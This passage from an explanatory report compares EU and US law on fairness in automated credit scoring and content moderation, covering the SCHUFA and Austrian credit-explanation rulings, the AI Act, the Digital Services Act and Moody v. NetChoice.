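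Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, if lenders nearly always follow a credit bureau's score, the bureau cannot rely on the argument that it only reports a probability and leaves the decision to them. It then needs a legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring and contains safeguards. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Human review protects people from decisions that nobody has considered, but it does not guarantee equality between groups, because human loan officers have also treated groups unequally.

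In February 2025 the Court ruled on what applicants may learn about automated credit assessments. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that the company behind such an assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not.

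A useful explanation might be that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two interests. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. Like an American notice, though, an explanation of this kind concerns one person. It could reveal that a score used her age or sex, but not how often the system wrongly refuses other women.

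### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, comes closer to requiring tests of how systems treat different groups. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They also have to document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Before using such a system, a lender has to assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

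The Act does not specify a fairness metric. It refers to discrimination that other laws prohibit, and EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. As with disparate impact, unequal results start an inquiry, and a good reason can justify them. The word "necessary" also leaves room to ask whether a less harmful model would work. Two developers could still comply with the Act's duty to look for bias if one measured approval rates and the other measured error rates.

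Developers need to know people's ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but European privacy law makes this difficult. The AI Act therefore allows them to process such data, with safeguards, when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. A developer may then use ethnicity to check a system even where equality law forbids using it to decide on a loan.

### Reasons, appeals and risks on platforms

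The main European law on content moderation is the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to most others since 2024. Under the act, a platform that removes a post, restricts its visibility or suspends an account generally has to tell the user which law or rule the content broke, what facts the platform relied on, and whether software was involved. Content moderation is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

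Platforms other than small companies must also give users at least six months to appeal a moderation decision for free. Software alone may not decide the appeal. People who reported a post can appeal too if the platform leaves it up. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

These rights help only people who use them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups, and restores every post whose author appeals. If 40 people from one group appeal and 10 from the other, 60 wrongful removals remain in the first group and 90 in the second. A procedure that treats everyone equally can therefore widen a gap between groups, for example if one group trusts the platform less and so appeals less often.

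Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year whether their services, including their moderation systems, create serious risks to fundamental rights such as free expression and non-discrimination. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act.

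The Act leaves platforms to decide how to measure discrimination, but it requires the largest ones to report indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language. The reports could show that a tool works well in German but badly in Maltese. They need not cover the errors BSR found in 2021, because Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages.

### Moderation as free speech in the United States

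American lawmakers have also tried to make platforms fair in a different sense, by requiring them to treat opinions equally. In 2021 Texas barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted how platforms moderate political candidates and news organisations. Both states also required platforms to explain their decisions to users. Under a rule like Texas's, a platform that leaves up posts condemning racism might have to leave up posts defending it.

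The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) but did not finally strike down either one. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might cover, such as private messages and online marketplaces. But the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a main feed according to its own standards, much like a newspaper editor. A state may not interfere with those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. Three justices called this discussion non-binding.

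On that reasoning, platforms may choose symmetric or asymmetric rules. Meta may protect religions more than political opinions, or allow an insult about one group and forbid it about another. The Court also told the lower courts to consider whether the duty to explain individual decisions unduly burdens the platforms' expression, so a requirement that Europe treats as basic might be unconstitutional in the United States.

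The majority left open how far the protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform is still expressing itself if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful. That question matters more now that companies are using language models to moderate content. A platform that puts a detailed policy in its prompt would have a stronger claim to protection than one that leaves the standard to the model.

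### Why lenders test and platforms mostly don't

No general American statute requires lenders to calculate an adverse impact ratio. Lenders have tested for disparities because a disparity could lead to liability and because examiners might ask about it. Concern about examiners was the stronger motive in the interviews by Black and colleagues. Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race and report it to the government, so outsiders can look for gaps even if the lender does not. The 2026 rule leaves these pressures in place for mortgages but weakens them for other loans. A few lenders have an explicit duty to test, including Earnest, which agreed to test its models every year.

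Platforms face much less legal pressure than lenders to compare outcomes across groups. Federal law bars lenders from discriminating when they make loans, but it treats many moderation decisions as the platform's own speech. Section 230, a 1996 law, also protects platforms from many lawsuits over the posts they remove or leave up. Even a user who could prove that a platform removed Black people's posts twice as often as white people's would have no obvious equivalent of the three-step claim against a lender.

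Privacy is also a practical obstacle, since platforms usually don't know their users' race or religion and have good reason not to collect it. A legislator might therefore hesitate to require error rates by users' race. But privacy is a much weaker reason not to require error rates by the group a post mentions, because a platform can test whether its software treats posts about different groups equally without knowing anything about who wrote them. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial services this way.
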